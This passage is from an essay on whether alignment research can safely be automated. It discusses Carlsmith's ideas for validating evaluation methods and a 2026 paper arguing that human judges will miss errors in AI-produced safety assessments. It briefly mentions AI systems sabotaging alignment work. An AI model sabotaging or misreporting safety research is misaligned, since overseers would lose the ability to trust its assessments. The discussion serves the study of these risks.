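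Carlsmith's strongest reason for optimism is that experiments can improve the evaluation methods themselves. He suggests, for example, a form of sandwiching in which physicists from other fields use a model to reach string theory results that researchers kept out of its training data. Researchers could also build a simulated civilisation, ask a model to predict what will happen in it, and then run the simulation to check. However, he is aiming for research at the level of the best human experts, so his optimism doesn't extend to systems far beyond them.

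A forum commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that he underestimates how much ordinary science depends on conceptual progress. This could mean either that people will struggle to evaluate more of science than he expects, or that they are better at judging concepts than the history of philosophy suggests.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more worried in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what to measure. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers have to measure substitutes such as honesty and argue that these are good enough. Even AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the work could then produce a convincing safety assessment with errors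 that nobody detects. Planting bad arguments, as Carlsmith proposes, would show how often judges miss mistakes that somebody knows how to write, but not how often they miss mistakes that everyone makes.
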